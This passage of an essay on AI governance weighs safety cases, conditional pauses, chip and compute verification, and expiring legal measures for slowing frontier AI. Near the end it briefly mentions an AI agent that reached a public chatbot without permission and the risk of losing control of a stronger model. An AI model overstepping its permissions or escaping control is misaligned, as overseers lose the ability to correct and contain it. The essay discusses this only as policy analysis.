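On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers should show that they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI didn't say who would enforce this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could review safety cases from all three, though companies that write their own standards have an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

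Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe anyway. AI developers could easily make the same assumption after several releases without a disaster. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that a run is unsafe, and to require reviewers to read that argument as well as the safety case.

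The reviewers also need to know how much risk is acceptable. Nobody can show that a frontier model is perfectly safe, so a rule that required this would be a permanent ban. If the rule required only "adequate" safety, a careless company could approve almost anything.

### Conditional pledges

People who would stop only if others did can sign a conditional pledge. Nobody has to stop until enough people have signed, and then all the signatories stop together.

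A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, proposed a pledge for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each signatory would agree to stop advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees of each company signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish a signature count for each company without naming it, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the pledge took effect.

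The post leaves N and K open. Suppose the stoppage requires 50 signatures at each company (N) and lasts three months (K). If 200 people sign at each of six companies and 49 sign at the seventh, 1,249 people have signed and nobody stops. One more signature at the seventh company would start the stoppage at all seven. The employees of the most reluctant company therefore have a veto. Requiring 50 signatures at any five of the companies would remove the veto, but the other two could then use the stoppage to catch up.

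Companies could make similar pledges, each with its own condition. Suppose there are five developers:

- A will pause if at least two of the five do, counting itself.
- B and C will each pause if at least three do.
- D will pause if at least four do.
- E won't pause at all.

Developers A, B, C and D can all pause because they meet one another's conditions. If D agreed to pause only if all five did, the other three could still pause without it. But if every developer set that condition, E's refusal would keep them all working. Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same has this weakness.

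Treaties often include such conditions. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect in 1989, less than two years after governments agreed to it. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 countries it names. Several haven't ratified it, including the United States and China, so it still isn't in force.

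A conditional pledge is especially useful in an assurance game because neither side has to risk stopping alone. In Grace's game, neither player would gain by breaking the pledge if the chance of doom were 50%. If it were 20%, each would gain by secretly building, so the pledge would need inspections and penalties.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines pledges with if-then commitments. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails. This stops any one company from deciding for itself whether the condition for pausing has been met. But antitrust law may again be an obstacle, as Felstead (2026) warned.

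Mowshowitz suggested a simpler arrangement after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic could hold back any new top-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next major upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic could start this without a signed agreement, and its rivals would have some reason to hold back too. But the arrangement would limit only releases, so both companies could keep training stronger models.

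Employees risk more by signing the pledge than by signing an ordinary open letter. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* warns that they could lose their jobs, that foreigners on some American visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and that Chinese researchers might face worse. Its author knows of no risk-free way to confirm where signatories work without alerting their employers. A commenter estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The author also accepts that researchers may soon have less power to slow AI by walking out, which is a good reason to organise any pledge early.

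The author thinks the pledge would be worthwhile even if it never took effect, because many signatures would show that researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, while a low number would show that the industry couldn't regulate itself. The second claim is weak. Researchers might refuse to sign because they fear losing their jobs or don't think their work is dangerous.

### Building verification early

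A promise to slow down is worth more if outsiders can check it, but the tools for checking can take years to build. Supporters of the nuclear test ban built theirs without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Their worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. If the treaty comes into force, its members will already be able to spot most violations.

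*Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that AI has nothing as complete, but some of the necessary tools are much closer to ready than others.

Inspection by people is the most advanced approach, though it works only at companies that let inspectors in. Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators get desks at Anthropic, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company can remove sensitive information. METR's November findings show that such inspections can produce useful results, even though companies haven't yet given evaluators everything they promised.

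Tracking chips is technically possible on a limited scale. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is probably within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers see where their chips are. An owner with something to hide could choose not to install it, and a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

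Checking what chips compute is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the owner's records. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a secret project used 1% of a country's registered chips, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the project's chips. Inspectors would still miss unregistered chips, so they would also need reliable records from the factories. The scheme is still largely a research proposal.

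Published measurements are hard to trust, although they are easy to collect. For example, OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The companies would have to agree on a shared set of test data and let someone else run the test before anyone could enforce a common limit.

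Verification can also create false confidence. An inspector might confirm that a company's main data centre is idle without learning that the company has rented computers in another country. A government should therefore test its verification system by hiding a few training runs and seeing whether inspectors can find them.

### Strong measures that expire

A legislature that fears a permanent mistake can adopt a strong measure for a limited time. A small example is the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants before a new model helps build its successors. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

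Putting an expiry date on governments' powers over AI partly addresses the worry that they will misuse those powers, because officials have to justify them again when they expire. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

Governments often renew emergency powers long after the emergency has ended. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than 40 years later. Britain's temporary anti-terrorism law of 1974 needed Parliament's approval every six months, and versions of it lasted for about 25 years before a permanent law replaced them. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act,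 and five years later it made 14 of them permanent.

Other measures end on time. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, although mass shootings had not ended. These are well-known cases, so they don't show how often temporary measures outlast their purpose. But they suggest that officials tend to keep powers useful to them, while restrictions with well-organised opponents are more likely to lapse.

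A halt to frontier training would probably be more like the weapons ban, because rich companies would lobby against renewing it. The power to inspect those companies might be more like surveillance, since security agencies could find other uses for it. Lawmakers should therefore worry that the halt will end too soon and that the inspection powers will last too long.

Short time limits on a halt make long safety projects difficult. Suppose a legislature halts AI training for a year and has an 80% chance of renewing the halt each time it expires. If researchers need five years to make AI safe, the halt has only a 41% chance of lasting that long. If the halt turns out to be unnecessary but the odds of renewal stay the same, it will still last five years on average.

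A better law could continue the halt until an independent body accepted a safety case, with a compulsory public review each year. The inspectors' extra powers could end on a fixed date unless the legislature voted to keep them. If the legislature became deadlocked, those powers would expire while the restriction on dangerous work stayed in place.

### Which caution norms does each device keep?

| Device | What it keeps | What it relaxes | How it is most likely to fail |
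|---|---|---|---|
| **If-then commitment** | Reversibility, and consent if voluntary | Modesty, once the trigger is reached | The company rewrites the trigger |
| **Safety case before work continues** | Reversibility | Modesty, and consent if a regulator decides | The review becomes paperwork |
| **Conditional pledge** | Consent, and reversibility if the pause is temporary | Modesty | Too few people sign |
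| **Early verification** | Modesty, and most reversibility | Consent, if a law requires inspection | Nobody uses the results |
| **Expiring measure** | Reversibility | Consent and modesty | It ends too soon or never ends |

All five keep most of the preference for reversible moves and give up modesty or consent more readily. People can reasonably attempt more when they can correct their mistakes, as with recombinant DNA and CFCs.

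### Can preparation become a substitute for acting?

A company could spend years improving its triggers, safety cases and audits while it builds ever more powerful models. Infobae made a similar complaint about Amodei's September plan. It called admitting evaluators a serious measure, but pointed out that letting others check Anthropic's work isn't the same as slowing it, and that the parts of the plan that would slow AI depended on other people. Preparation can also reduce support for a law, as the nudge did for the carbon tax in Hagmann's experiments.

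In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that developers should release early versions of their risk management and then improve them, as they do with AI products. He thinks this may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. On this view, refusing to use an imperfect safeguard is a form of passivity.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some support. It had defined a critical level of cybersecurity capability before Astra approached it, so it didn't have to argue first about what would count as dangerous. It also used its 11-day pause in September to tighten security. But improving safeguards through experience works only if the early mistakes are survivable. A company can learn from an agent that reaches a public chatbot without permission, but it might not be able to recover from losing control of a much stronger model.

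Preparation is therefore a poor substitute for a limit when the next mistake could be irreversible. Preparation is more likely to lead to action if missing a deadline has consequences. For example, a law could give governments until July 2028 to set up inspections of large training runs. If they missed the deadline, a simple cap on computing power would automatically take effect and remain until the inspections were ready. Companies that disliked the cap would have a reason to help finish the inspection system, and delay would no longer benefit those who wanted no limits. Legislators could end the cap early only by voting to repeal it.
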